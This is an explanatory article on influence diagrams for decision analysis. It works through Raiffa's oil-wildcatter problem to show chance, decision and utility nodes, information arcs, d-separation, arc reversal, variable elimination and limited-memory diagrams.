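# Influence diagrams: how they separate what an agent chooses, what it forecasts and what it observes

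## What is an influence diagram, and what was it invented for?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what a decision-maker chooses, what she is unsure about and what she cares about. The arrows between them, called arcs, show which of these bear on which. The diagram is paired with probabilities for the uncertain outcomes and payoffs for the results, which a computer can use to work out which plan does best on average. Decision analysts, who advise firms and governments on choices under uncertainty, developed the method in the 1970s. Game theorists and AI researchers have since adapted it to their own problems.

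One textbook problem turns up throughout this literature, and it is small enough to work by hand. It comes from Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis*. An oil wildcatter, someone who drills exploratory wells on unproven land, holds an option on a site and must decide whether to drill before the option expires. The hole may turn out dry, wet or soaking. Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, a teaching version of the problem, has these figures, with money in thousands of dollars:

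| | Dry | Wet | Soaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Net result of drilling | −70 | 50 | 200 |
| Net result of not drilling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Drilling costs a fixed 70, which the middle row already takes into account. Before deciding whether to drill, the wildcatter can pay 10 for a seismic test of the rock below, which gives him imperfect evidence about the oil. GeneNetwork hosts a script, based on a different textbook, that uses the same probabilities, payoffs and test cost.

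### Probability on a graph

A random variable, such as the amount of oil under the site, is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Decision analysts usually treat these probabilities as subjective. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) defines a subjective probability as a person's degree of belief, given what that person currently knows. On this view, the wildcatter can have a probability for oil at a site where nobody has ever drilled.

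A conditional probability table shows how a variable depends on its parents, which are the variables with arcs into its node. The table lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) gives a medical example in which a disease causes a pathological state, which in turn causes a symptom. The disease affects 10% of patients. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom appears in 70% of patients with the pathological state and 20% of those without it.

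A Bayesian network, or belief network, is a set of random variables joined by arcs that never lead round in a circle, with one such table for each variable. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The chance that a patient has the disease, the pathological state and the symptom is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, so listing all their probabilities takes seven numbers (the eighth follows because all eight sum to one), while the network takes five. With twenty yes-or-no variables in a row, each the parent of the next, the network takes 39 numbers and the complete list takes over a million.

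The saving comes from the missing arcs. No arc runs from the disease to the symptom, because Shenoy assumes that the disease produces the symptom only through the pathological state. A physician who already knew whether the patient had the pathological state would learn nothing more about the symptom from finding out whether the patient had the disease. This is called conditional independence. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who knows C, learning B does not change the probability of A. In symbols, P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

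Three small patterns of arcs determine which independencies a graph implies. Shachter gives an everyday example of each in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*.

- **Chain.** A stock's value yesterday influences its value today, which influences its value tomorrow. If those are the only arcs, yesterday's value helps to forecast tomorrow's only for someone who has not seen today's.
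- **Fork.** Many coins favour one side when spun on a table. The coin's bias influences every spin, so a run of heads is evidence about the bias and hence about the next spin. Anyone who knew the bias exactly could ignore the earlier spins.
- **Collider.** A cold and a cat allergy both cause sneezing. Ordinarily, news about one is no news about the other. But once a visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze, ruling out the allergy makes a cold more likely.

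So knowing the middle variable removes a dependence in the chain and the fork, and creates one in the collider. Shachter's visitor then notices scratches on the furniture, which gives a longer path: cold → sneezing ← cat allergy ← cat → scratches. Before she sneezes, the scratches have no bearing on whether she has a cold. After she sneezes, they make a cold less likely, because they make a cat more likely, a cat makes the allergy more likely, and the allergy would explain the sneezing without a cold. If she then sees the cat, the scratches again have no bearing on whether she has a cold.

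The general rule is d-separation (the "d" is for "directional"). It applies to two variables and a set of other variables whose values are known, and it considers every path between the two, ignoring which way the arrows point. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or a fork on that path. A collider blocks the path unless its value, or the value of any variable further along the arrows from it, is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are d-separated, and they are independent given what is known. Verma and Pearl, in *Causal Networks* (reissued in 2013), showed that the rule is sound, meaning that any independence read off the graph this way holds whatever numbers the tables contain.

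Variables connected by an open path can still be independent. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two spun coins match. Both coins have arcs to the prize, but if each coin is fair, seeing only one doesn't help predict whether the player wins.

Mistakes about independence can be expensive and are hard to spot in equations. Shachter recounts that for many years, the accepted model of bidding for contracts contained a hidden assumption that once a bidder knows her own bid, rival bids provide no further information about the contract's value. Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error in 1971, after studying bids for Gulf Coast leases on which oil companies had overspent by many millions of dollars. The correct graph is a fork in which the contract's true value influences every bid. Winning is therefore evidence of having bid too much, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

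### Expected utility

To recommend an action, decision theory needs utilities as well as probabilities. A utility is a number for how much the decision-maker values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Henrion and colleagues note that this recommendation follows from a few axioms about consistent beliefs and preferences. They also note that it is a standard for how people should choose, and that it describes their actual choices poorly, since psychologists have found that people depart from it in systematic ways.

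If the wildcatter counts dollars as utility, drilling straight away has an expected utility of

0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20,

against 0 for walking away. So he should drill rather than give up the site. Whether he should pay for the test first depends on how accurate it is.

Utility need not rise in proportion to dollars. The Harvard University case study also describes a more cautious wildcatter, with a total wealth of 100, who would trade an even chance of 300 or nothing for a certain 100, although the gamble is worth 150 on average. An analyst can represent him with a utility function that rises more slowly as he gets richer. The usual version of the problem leaves out this caution and uses dollars as the measure of utility.

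### The wildcatter's diagram

An influence diagram is roughly a Bayesian network with two more types of node, for decisions and utilities. By convention, decisions are rectangles, uncertain variables (chance nodes) are ovals and utilities are diamonds. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, draw the wildcatter's problem with six nodes.

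- *Test* is a decision node: order the seismic test or not.
- *Drill* is a decision node: drill or not.
- *Oil* is a chance node with the values dry, wet and soaking. No arc enters it, so its table is just the three probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
- *Seismic result* is a chance node. In the GeneNetwork script its values are no structure (a bad sign), open structure, closed structure (the best sign), and "no result" for the case where he orders no test.
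- *Test cost* is a utility node, worth −10 if he tests and 0 if he does not.
- *Drilling payoff* is a utility node, containing the payoffs in the table above.

Seven arcs connect the nodes. *Oil* and *Test* each have an arc to *Seismic result*, because the result depends on the oil in the ground and on whether the wildcatter paid for a test. The table for that node therefore covers six combinations. *Test* also has an arc to *Test cost*, and *Oil* and *Drill* each have an arc to *Drilling payoff*. The last two arcs, from *Test* and *Seismic result* to *Drill*, are information arcs, which mean that he will know both things when he decides whether to drill. Bielza and colleagues point out that the arc from *Test* to *Drill* can be left out, on the standard assumption that a decision-maker remembers her earlier choices. The wildcatter's total utility is the sum of the two utility nodes.

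The missing arcs matter as much as the ones drawn. There is no arc from *Oil* to *Drill* because he has to decide whether to drill before he finds out what is underground. There is also none from *Test* to *Oil*, because a seismic test does not change the geology.

### Why decision trees were a burden

Before influence diagrams, analysts drew decision trees, which descend from the game trees of von Neumann and Morgenstern. A tree starts at a single root and branches at every choice and every uncertain event, in the order the decision-maker meets them. Each path from the root to a tip is one complete scenario. To find the best plan, the analyst works back from the tips, averaging over the branches at each uncertain event and keeping the best branch at each choice.

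The wildcatter's tree is manageable. If a branch ends when the wildcatter decides not to drill, the tree has 16 tips, four without the test and twelve with it. But the number of tips multiplies with each added variable. Shenoy shows that a problem with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ scenarios when every variable appears in each scenario. Fifty such variables would produce more than 10¹⁵ scenarios, too many to draw or store as a tree.

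A less obvious drawback of decision trees is the order of their branches. Shenoy's physician sees the symptom first and may never see the disease, so her tree has to begin with the symptom and needs the probability of disease *given* the symptom. Medical experts find it easier to supply the probability of symptoms given diseases, so the analyst must convert the probabilities before the tree is complete. In this case the symptom appears in 30.75% of all patients, and 48.94% of those have the pathological state. Shenoy counts 30 arithmetic operations for a straightforward conversion and 29 for solving the finished tree. An influence diagram uses the expert's original probability tables unchanged.

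Trees also obscure independence. In the physician's tree, the probability of disease for a patient with the pathological state is 0.3721 whether or not the symptom appeared. The number repeats because the disease is linked to the symptom only through the pathological state, but a reader has to notice the repetition. The analyst can merge the repeated branches to save work, but only if she happened to place the disease after the pathological state when she drew the tree. The graph shows the same independence by having no arc between the disease and the symptom.

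In Shenoy's example, the saving is small. Solving the influence diagram directly takes 49 operations, compared with 59 for the decision tree. The case for diagrams is that they save more work on larger problems and make it easier to get probabilities from experts.

Trees are better than influence diagrams at representing the many problems in which the available options, or the events that can follow, differ from branch to branch, because a tree omits whatever cannot happen. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an electricity firm choosing between two reactor designs or no reactor, with an optional test of one design. The tree for this problem has 21 scenarios. A standard influence diagram needs dummy values to give the problem a uniform structure, and expanding it into a tree produces 144 scenarios. The wildcatter's "no result" is a dummy value of this type. Researchers have proposed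 several extensions of the formalism to handle such cases, but they make the notation more complicated.

### From the Persian Gulf to a general language

Influence diagrams began as a way to get smaller decision trees, with merged branches and fewer probabilities to assess. In 1973 the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, was working for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The group wanted to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure what the agency's information was worth, to judge whether the region deserved more intelligence resources. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006), the region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. Bielza and colleagues credit Allen Miller with devising the graphical convention and Ronald Howard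 with coining the name.

Stanford Research Institute worked on software at the same time. *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, its progress report to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, records a $155,000 contract that ran from June 1974 to September 1975, with James Matheson as principal investigator and Miller as project scientist. A longer report under the same contract followed in 1976.

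Most later authors cite a paper by Howard and Matheson. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, explains that it circulated as a 1981 technical report, which interested readers had to track down because no journal had published it. *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005, together with Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, which dates the invention to the mid-1970s and describes the gain as replacing "awkward manipulations of decision trees" with a single representation.

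Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, claimed that computers could process the new diagrams as formal statements of a problem, and that the diagrams were also "easily understood by people in all walks of life and degrees of technical proficiency". They saw them as a bridge between qualitative and quantitative descriptions, and distinguished three levels at which one can specify a diagram: relation, function and number. At the level of relation, one specifies only that the wildcatter's payoff depends on the oil and on whether he drills. At the level of function, one adds that the payoff is revenue minus cost if he drills and zero otherwise. The values 70, 50 and 200 belong to the level of number. A geologist with no training in probability could check the relations and point out a missing arc.

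The claim about computers took some years to become fully true. Analysts at first used the diagram to set up a problem, then converted it into a decision tree to solve it. Scott Olmsted and then Ross Shachter later found ways to solve the diagram directly. The claim about people is supported mostly by practitioners' reports. The SRI group reported, with some surprise, that the diagrams helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other, and Horvitz considers communication with non-experts the method's greatest strength. However, Bielza and colleagues cite a study by Pauker and Wong which found that influence diagrams had spread slowly in medicine, where trees remained dominant.

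AI researchers were also slow to adopt influence diagrams. One reason, according to Judea Pearl's *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), is that the original version lacked a formal basis for features such as the explicit encoding of independencies. Influence diagrams came before Bayesian networks, which Pearl did much to develop, but AI researchers had little contact with decision analysts in the early 1980s and worked out d-separation and their own algorithms separately.

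## What makes a variable a decision, an uncertainty or an observation?

The analyst has to supply different information for each of the three node shapes in the wildcatter's diagram. For a chance node, she supplies the possible values and a conditional probability table. For a utility node, she supplies a payoff function, which gives a number for every combination of the parents' values. For a decision node, she lists only the alternatives, such as "drill" and "don't drill" for the *Drill* node, and assigns no probability to either. Jenzarli (2013), in *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams*, defines decision variables as the variables without conditional probabilities.

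The gap exists because the wildcatter will fill it himself. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) describes chance nodes as events outside the decision-maker's direct control. The wildcatter influences the seismic result indirectly, since he gets one only if he orders a test. But he can't choose whether it shows a closed structure, so the result is a chance node.

Control also depends on whose diagram it is. Shachter considers a screening test for a disease. The treatment that follows the test is a decision in the patient's diagram, but it is a chance node in the diagram of the health care provider deciding whether to offer the test, because someone other than the provider will choose it.

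### Filling the empty slot

A decision rule for a decision node gives an action for every combination of values that the decision-maker might have observed before making that decision. A policy consists of one decision rule for each decision node. For example, the wildcatter's policy could be to order the test, then drill only if it shows an open or closed structure.

*Test* has no parents, so its rule is a single action. *Drill* has two parents, with two and four values, so its rule needs an action for each of the eight combinations. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for *Drill* and, with the two for *Test*, 512 policies. Most of these policies differ only in their actions for combinations that cannot happen, such as a closed-structure result when he ordered no test. There are only ten distinct behaviours: eight ways of responding to the three possible test results, and two ways of acting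 without a test.

A decision rule can take the form of a probability table, with a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for the others. Jenzarli points out that a policy therefore turns an influence diagram into a Bayesian network, since every variable now has a table. As before, multiplying the tables gives the probability of each complete combination of values, called the joint distribution:

P(all values | policy) = ∏ P(x | parents of x) × ∏ δ(d | observations at d)

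The first product covers every node that is not a decision. The second covers the decision nodes, and δ stands for the decision rule at each. With t for the test decision, o for the oil, s for the seismic result and d for the drilling decision, the wildcatter's version is

P(t, o, s, d) = δ(t) × P(o) × P(s | o, t) × δ(d | t, s)

The utility nodes drop out here because their values follow with certainty from the other four.

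In the Harvard figures, a test at a soaking site has a 0.5 chance of showing a closed structure. Under the policy above, there is a 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 probability that the wildcatter tests, the site is soaking, the test shows a closed structure and he drills. That scenario has a utility of 200 − 10 = 190. The policy's expected utility is the average utility of all possible scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

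Without a policy, there is no joint distribution over all four variables. The tables for the oil and the seismic result give probabilities only for a given pair of actions, and Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, write the distribution of the chance variables as conditional on the decisions. If we multiplied just those two tables and summed over every combination of the four variables, the total would be 4, one for each pair of actions, instead of the 1 that a probability distribution requires. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, use this separation between the chance tables and the policy. Their method calculates the chance part of the product and the utility of each scenario in advance, and the choice of policy then determines which scenarios count.

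Some chance nodes also have tables containing only zeros and ones. These are deterministic nodes, which analysts usually draw with a double border. In Shachter's coin-spinning contest, the prize is a deterministic node because the two coins determine it. The player may still be uncertain about the prize if she hasn't seen the coins. Once the wildcatter adopts a deterministic rule, *Drill* has the same type of table as the prize. However, he can replace his rule with a better one, while the contest's rules fix the prize table.

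### Uncertain at one decision, observed at the next

Influence diagrams have no separate node shape for observations. Whether an agent observes a variable before a decision depends on whether the variable is a parent of that decision (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021, *Agent Incentives*). The seismic result is a chance node with the same probability table throughout, but it is uncertain when the wildcatter decides whether to order the test and observed when he decides whether to drill. The oil is uncertain at both decisions.

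Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, write the order of events for a problem with two decisions as

I₀ ≺ D₁ ≺ I₁ ≺ D₂ ≺ I₂

Here D₁ and D₂ are the decisions. I₀ contains the chance variables that the decision-maker observes before the first decision, I₁ contains those she observes between the two decisions, and I₂ contains those she has not observed when she makes the second. For the wildcatter, I₀ is empty, I₁ contains the seismic result and I₂ contains the oil variable.

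Shachter distinguishes observations of this type, which the decision-maker has yet to make when she draws the diagram, from evidence she already has. The Harvard wildcatter, for example, has records of earlier drillings in the basin and has discussed the site with his geologist. He conditions on what he knows, so he needs no decision rule for the other things the geologist might have told him. His probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the oil already take the advice into account.

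Suppose instead that the wildcatter had inherited a finished seismic survey showing a closed structure. He would replace the three probabilities with the probabilities given that result, 0.208, 0.375 and 0.417, and would only have to decide whether to drill. If he were still waiting for the survey, he would have to keep the original probabilities and plan for all three possible survey results.

*Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) adds that evidence already in hand must not be a descendant of any decision, meaning that no path along the arrows may lead from a decision to that evidence. For example, a survey the wildcatter already has cannot depend on a choice he hasn't made yet.

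Observing a variable means knowing its value for certain. If the wildcatter suspected that the survey firm sometimes recorded results incorrectly, he would not have observed the seismic result. Shachter handles this by adding a node for the report, with an arc from the true result and a table showing how often the two disagree. The information arc then runs from the report to *Drill*.

### What an arc into a decision means

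An arc's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. Jenzarli notes that the type of node it starts from makes no difference. For example, the arc from the decision node *Test* to *Seismic result* means that the probabilities of the result depend on the test decision, while the arc from *Test* to *Drill* means that the agent knows the test decision when deciding whether to drill.

The harm a mistaken arc does depends on the kind of node it enters. An unnecessary arc into a chance node adds repeated entries to the node's table but leaves the answer unchanged, but one into a decision node changes the problem, because it assumes the decision-maker will have information that she won't. Leaving out an information arc can be just as serious. Without the arc from *Seismic result* to *Drill*, the test would still cost 10 but could not affect the drilling decision, so the best policy would be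 to skip it.

An agent knows a variable when making a decision only if a direct arc runs from that variable to the decision. A path runs from *Oil* through *Seismic result* to *Drill*, but the wildcatter sees only the result. Shachter gives a similar example of a holidaymaker who sees a long-range forecast before she puts down a deposit. The weather influences the forecast, and the forecast has an arc to her booking, but she books without knowing the weather.

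The decision-maker is free to ignore what she knows. In Jenzarli's terms, a decision rule that ignores one of the parents in effect deletes that information arc. An information arc also doesn't limit the options. In the reactor problem that Bielza and colleagues discuss, the regulator will not license the advanced design after a bad test result, but an arc from the result to the building decision means only that the firm will know the result. Bielza and colleagues rule out the forbidden choice by giving it an enormous negative payoff. Jenzarli proposes a separate type of arc into decision nodes for such constraints.

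### Remembering earlier observations

In a problem with many decisions, most of the information arcs would show only that the decision-maker remembers her earlier choices and observations. Analysts usually omit these arcs, such as the one from *Test* to *Drill*, and assume no-forgetting instead. Each decision then has among its parents every earlier decision and everything the decision-maker observed before it, so the decisions must come in a definite order. *Oil* is a parent of *Seismic result*, but it does not become a parent of *Drill* because she never observed it.

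In the standard problem, a wildcatter who forgot whether he had ordered a test could work it out, because "no result" occurs only when there was no test. Memory matters more in Jenzarli's version, where he can choose between a cheap test and an advanced one at a site with a 60% chance of oil. A result of "open structure" is a bad sign. It lowers the chance of oil to 25% if it comes from the cheap test and to 7% if it comes from the advanced one. A wildcatter who had forgotten which test he ordered could not tell which figure applied. At Jenzarli's prices he would not drill in either case, but with a more valuable well the difference could change his decision.

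No-forgetting is an assumption about the decision-maker, and it can be false. Terho and colleagues define influence diagrams without requiring it.

### Why a consequence cannot be an observation

An analyst can consider adding an information arc to a decision from any variable that is not a consequence of that decision. Shachter gives the example of a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is usually fatal without treatment. The standard drug has serious side effects. Before deciding whether to take it, she would like to know whether she will recover. But her decision influences her recovery, so an arc from recovery to the decision would create a cycle, which influence diagrams cannot contain.

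Letting a decision depend on its own effect can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a drug always worked and nobody recovered without it. If a patient could foresee whether she would recover, she might adopt the rule "take the drug only if I am not going to recover". If she were going to recover, she would not take the drug, and so would not recover. If she were not going to recover, she would take it and recover. No combination of values fits both the rule and the drug's effects.

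A variable that a decision-maker happens not to observe is different from one that she could not observe even in principle. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker but not the person's physical activity. A better sensor could in principle measure that activity, and the designers could then add an arc from it to the recommendation. They could not add an arc from the resulting fitness, because the recommendation affects it.

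Variables can be hard to classify when two of them share a name. Heckerman and Shachter use an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. The number of eggs in the omelette after the decision is a consequence, so the cook cannot observe it before deciding. The number of eggs in the bowl before the decision is a different variable, which the cook can observe by counting. A single variable can also be a consequence of one decision and an observation for a later one, as the seismic result is for the wildcatter.

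### What the wrong label costs

Suppose that no seismic test is available. The wildcatter then has one decision, whether to drill, and one uncertainty, the oil. Keeping the same payoffs and probabilities but changing the role of either variable gives very different values for the site, in thousands of dollars:

| How the diagram treats the problem | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| He chooses whether to drill without seeing the oil (correct) | 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 | 20 |
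| He sees the oil, then chooses whether to drill | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 | 55 |
| He chooses both the oil and whether to drill | Best payoff in the table | 200 |
| The oil is uncertain, and a fair coin decides whether he drills | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 | 10 |

The figure of 55 is correct only if he learns the state of the site before deciding whether to drill. The best rule in that diagram is to drill if the site is wet or soaking and not to drill if it is dry. He can't follow this rule, because he would have to drill to find out the site's state. If he bought the option for 40, believing the site to be worth 55, he would lose 20 on average.

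The figure of 200 is wrong because it assumes he can choose how much oil the site holds. Making the oil a decision node removes its probabilities from the calculation, so the best policy is to choose a soaking site and drill it. He can carry out only the drilling, which happens to be the best action anyway. But the diagram would give the same policy and the same value of 200 even if the true chances were 99% dry and 1% soaking, in which case drilling would lose 67.3 on average.

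With the coin flip, the wildcatter treats his own choice as something that will happen to him. An investor who knew only that wildcatters like him drill half the time might reasonably value the site at 10. But if the wildcatter drills with probability p, his expected utility is 20p, so he does best by setting p to 1 and drilling for certain. Jenzarli argues more generally that the expected utility of a randomised rule is an average over fixed rules, so it cannot exceed that of the best fixed rule. Whether an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its own choice is a separate question. For planning, the more basic problem is that a diagram without a decision node has nothing to optimise, so it gives a forecast of 10 but no advice to drill.

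## How is the best plan computed from the diagram?

The wildcatter has only ten distinct policies, so he could calculate the expected utility of each and choose the best. Most real problems have too many policies for that. The usual approach is to work backwards from the last decision, as with a decision tree.

His problem still lacks figures for the accuracy of the seismic test. The usual version gives each result these probabilities:

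| Test result | Dry site | Wet site | Soaking site |
|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Open structure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Closed structure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Suppose he has ordered the test and it shows a closed structure. The table gives the probability of that result at each type of site, but he needs the probability of each type of site given the result. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. He multiplies each site's original probability by the chance of a closed structure there, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for dry, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for wet and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for soaking. These add up to 0.24, the overall chance of a closed structure. Dividing each by 0.24 gives the updated probabilities, and drilling then has an expected payoff of 87.5. The same steps work for the other two results:

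| Test result | Chance of result | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected payoff from drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 | −30.5 |
| Open structure | 0.35 | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 | 32.9 |
| Closed structure | 0.24 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 87.5 |

After a test, he should therefore drill unless it shows no structure. Before he sees the result, the expected value of this rule is 0.41 × 0 + 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.24 × 87.5 = 32.5. Subtracting 10 for the test leaves 22.5, compared with 20 for drilling without one, so the best plan starts with the test. The test helps only because it can stop him from drilling a bad site, and he should skip it if it costs more than 12.5.

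### The same calculation on the graph

Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) showed how to compute the best plan directly on the diagram. The method removes nodes until a single utility node remains, which holds the expected utility of the best plan.

Averaging removes a chance node whose only outgoing arc leads to a utility node. The utility node takes over the chance node's parents, and its new payoffs are averages over the removed variable. Maximising removes a decision node whose only outgoing arc leads to a utility node, if the agent observes everything else the utility depends on. The analyst writes down the best action for each combination of observations before deleting the node. Arc reversal uses Bayes' rule to reverse an arc between two chance nodes, each of which also acquires the other's parents. Shachter notes that reversal works only if no other path along the arrows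 runs from the first node to the second, because otherwise the reversed arc would complete a cycle.

For the wildcatter, the steps are as follows.

1. *Drill* is the last decision, but it cannot go yet, because its payoff also depends on *Oil*, which he has not seen.
2. *Oil* has arcs to both *Drilling payoff* and *Seismic result*. Reverse the arc to *Seismic result*. *Oil* now has *Seismic result* and *Test* as parents, and its table contains the updated probabilities above. If he orders no test, the original 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 still apply.
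3. Average out *Oil*. Drilling is now worth −30.5, 32.9 or 87.5 after a test, depending on the result, and 20 without one.
4. Maximise over *Drill*, since he observes everything else that the payoff now depends on. Record the rule "drill unless the test shows no structure".
5. Average out *Seismic result*, which leaves a drilling payoff of 32.5 with a test and 20 without.
6. Add the test cost, which gives 22.5 and 20, and maximise over *Test*.

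### Why the order matters

What the wildcatter observes, and when, determines the order of the steps. In one line, the calculation is

max over t of { cost(t) + Σₛ max over d of [ Σₒ P(o) × P(s | o, t) × payoff(o, d) ] }

where t is the test decision, s the seismic result, d the drilling decision and o the oil. The innermost operation comes first. The sum over the oil is inside the drilling choice because he drills without seeing the oil. The drilling choice is inside the sum over results because he can respond to each result separately. In a longer problem, the analyst likewise averages over whatever the agent never observes, maximises over the last decision, averages over what the agent learns just before that decision, and so on back to the start.

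Swapping an average with a maximum changes the problem. If the average over the oil were taken outside the maximum over drilling, the value without a test would rise to 55, which is what the problem is worth to a wildcatter who sees the oil before deciding whether to drill. If the maximum over drilling were taken outside the average over test results, he would have to decide before seeing the result, and ordering the test would leave him with 20 − 10 = 10. Swapping two neighbouring averages or two neighbouring maxima does not change the answer.

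### Variable elimination and its cost

Variable elimination does the same calculation using only the tables, without reversing arcs. To eliminate a variable, a program multiplies the probability and payoff tables that include it, then sums over the variable's values if it is a chance variable or takes the maximum if it is a decision. The result is a new table over the other variables in those tables.

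Eliminating the oil this way gives −12.5, 11.5 and 21 for drilling after the three test results. These are the earlier payoffs of −30.5, 32.9 and 87.5, each multiplied by the probability of its test result. The best actions are unchanged, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a payoff's sign. Taking the larger of each number and zero, then adding, gives 0 + 11.5 + 21 = 32.5, as before.

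The time and memory needed depend mainly on the size of the largest table the program has to build. A table over w variables with k values each has kʷ entries. Treewidth, the standard measure of this difficulty, is one less than the number of variables in the largest table under the best elimination order.

Decisions restrict the order in which variables can be eliminated, which can make the tables much larger. Suppose a gambler watches twenty spins of a coin with an unknown bias, then bets on the next spin. Her rule for the bet has to cover every sequence she might see, so the program must eliminate the bias while all twenty spins are still in the calculation. That produces a table with over a million rows. The number of heads would be just as informative and has only 21 possible values, but elimination does not produce this summary, so the analyst has to add it to the diagram.

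The graph can show which earlier information a decision can ignore, which reduces the computation. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) models a simplified poker game in which a player changes cards twice, then decides whether to call or fold. By then he has observed or chosen eight variables. A d-separation check shows that he needs to consider only the last of his three hands. He still needs to remember how many cards he changed in the second round, because his opponent saw that before she called. If he changed none, she probably suspected a strong hand, so her call suggests that her own hand is strong too.

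### Combinations that cannot happen

Some table entries are wasted on impossible cases. The wildcatter's diagram, which includes the dummy value "no result", expands to 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 48 scenarios, but his decision tree has only 16.

Jensen and Nielsen consider the dummy value adequate for a single test but not for several. If a doctor can order two tests in either order, each testing decision must list both tests as options, and each result node must list every outcome of both. The diagram must also rule out repeating a test. Jensen and Nielsen call the representation "quite inhuman" when there are more than two tests.

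Bielza and colleagues compare several remedies. Smith, Holtzman and Matheson keep the graph but replace its tables with small trees that list only the possible cases. The trees remove the surplus scenarios and can exclude forbidden actions directly, but the dummy value remains. Covaliu and Oliver add a second graph that shows the order of events. In the wildcatter's case, it would have an arc from *Test* straight to *Drill*, labelled "if no test". This graph needs no dummy value, but the probabilities stay in an ordinary influence diagram that does, so the two graphs do not match. All the payoffs must also go into one large table, which makes the problem slower to solve. Demirer and Shenoy put the probabilities and payoffs into the second graph, which gives the reader more kinds of node to learn.

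### Planning without a full memory

No-forgetting also makes tables grow. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) gives the example of a farmer who keeps a pig for four months before selling it. A healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300. The pig has a 10% chance of being sick in the first month. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig, and the farmer can then pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and clears 90% of healthy ones. Without an injection, a healthy pig has a 20% chance of being sick the next month, and a sick pig has a 90% chance of staying sick. An injection reduces these chances to 10% and 50%.

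If the farmer remembers everything, his rule for the third month depends on three test results and two earlier decisions, which gives 32 combinations. With twelve monthly visits, the last rule would cover more than eight million combinations. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore drop the "no-forgetting" assumption that the agent remembers all earlier observations and decisions. In their limited-memory influence diagrams, an agent knows only the variables with arcs into the current decision. A farmer who keeps no records has a rule with two entries each month, one for a positive test and one for a negative.

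With these figures, forgetting earlier test results costs the farmer only 2.4 kroner per pig. With full records, his best plan is to give no injection in the first month, inject in the second only if both tests so far were positive, and inject in the third if either of the last two tests was positive. This plan is worth 729.2 kroner per pig. Without records, his best plan is to give no injection in the first month and then inject whenever the current test is positive, which is worth 726.8 kroner. Never injecting is worth 669.4 kroner.

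Limited-memory diagrams also suit teams whose members cannot share everything they know. Each member's decision has arcs only from what that member observes.

### Improving one rule at a time

Working backwards can fail when no-forgetting doesn't hold. The forgetful farmer's best rule for the third month depends on how likely the pig is to be sick by then, which depends on his rules for the first two months. Lauritzen and Nilsson propose *single policy updating* for such cases. It starts from any complete plan, holds all the decision rules but one fixed, and replaces that one with the best rule given the others. It repeats this for each decision in turn until a full cycle brings no improvement. No step can lower the expected utility, and the number of deterministic plans is finite, so the process always ends.

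However, updating can end at a plan that is not the best. Suppose the wildcatter starts with the plan "order no test, drill if there is no result, and otherwise don't drill", which is worth 20. Since he would never drill after a test, ordering one would lose him 10. And since he never orders a test, changing what he would do after one makes no difference. Changing either rule alone gains nothing, so updating can stop at 20 even though another plan is worth 22.5.

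A random starting plan avoids this. If the wildcatter initially tosses a coin to decide whether to test, every test result has some chance of occurring. Updating *Drill* first gives the right action for each result, and updating *Test* next gives 22.5.

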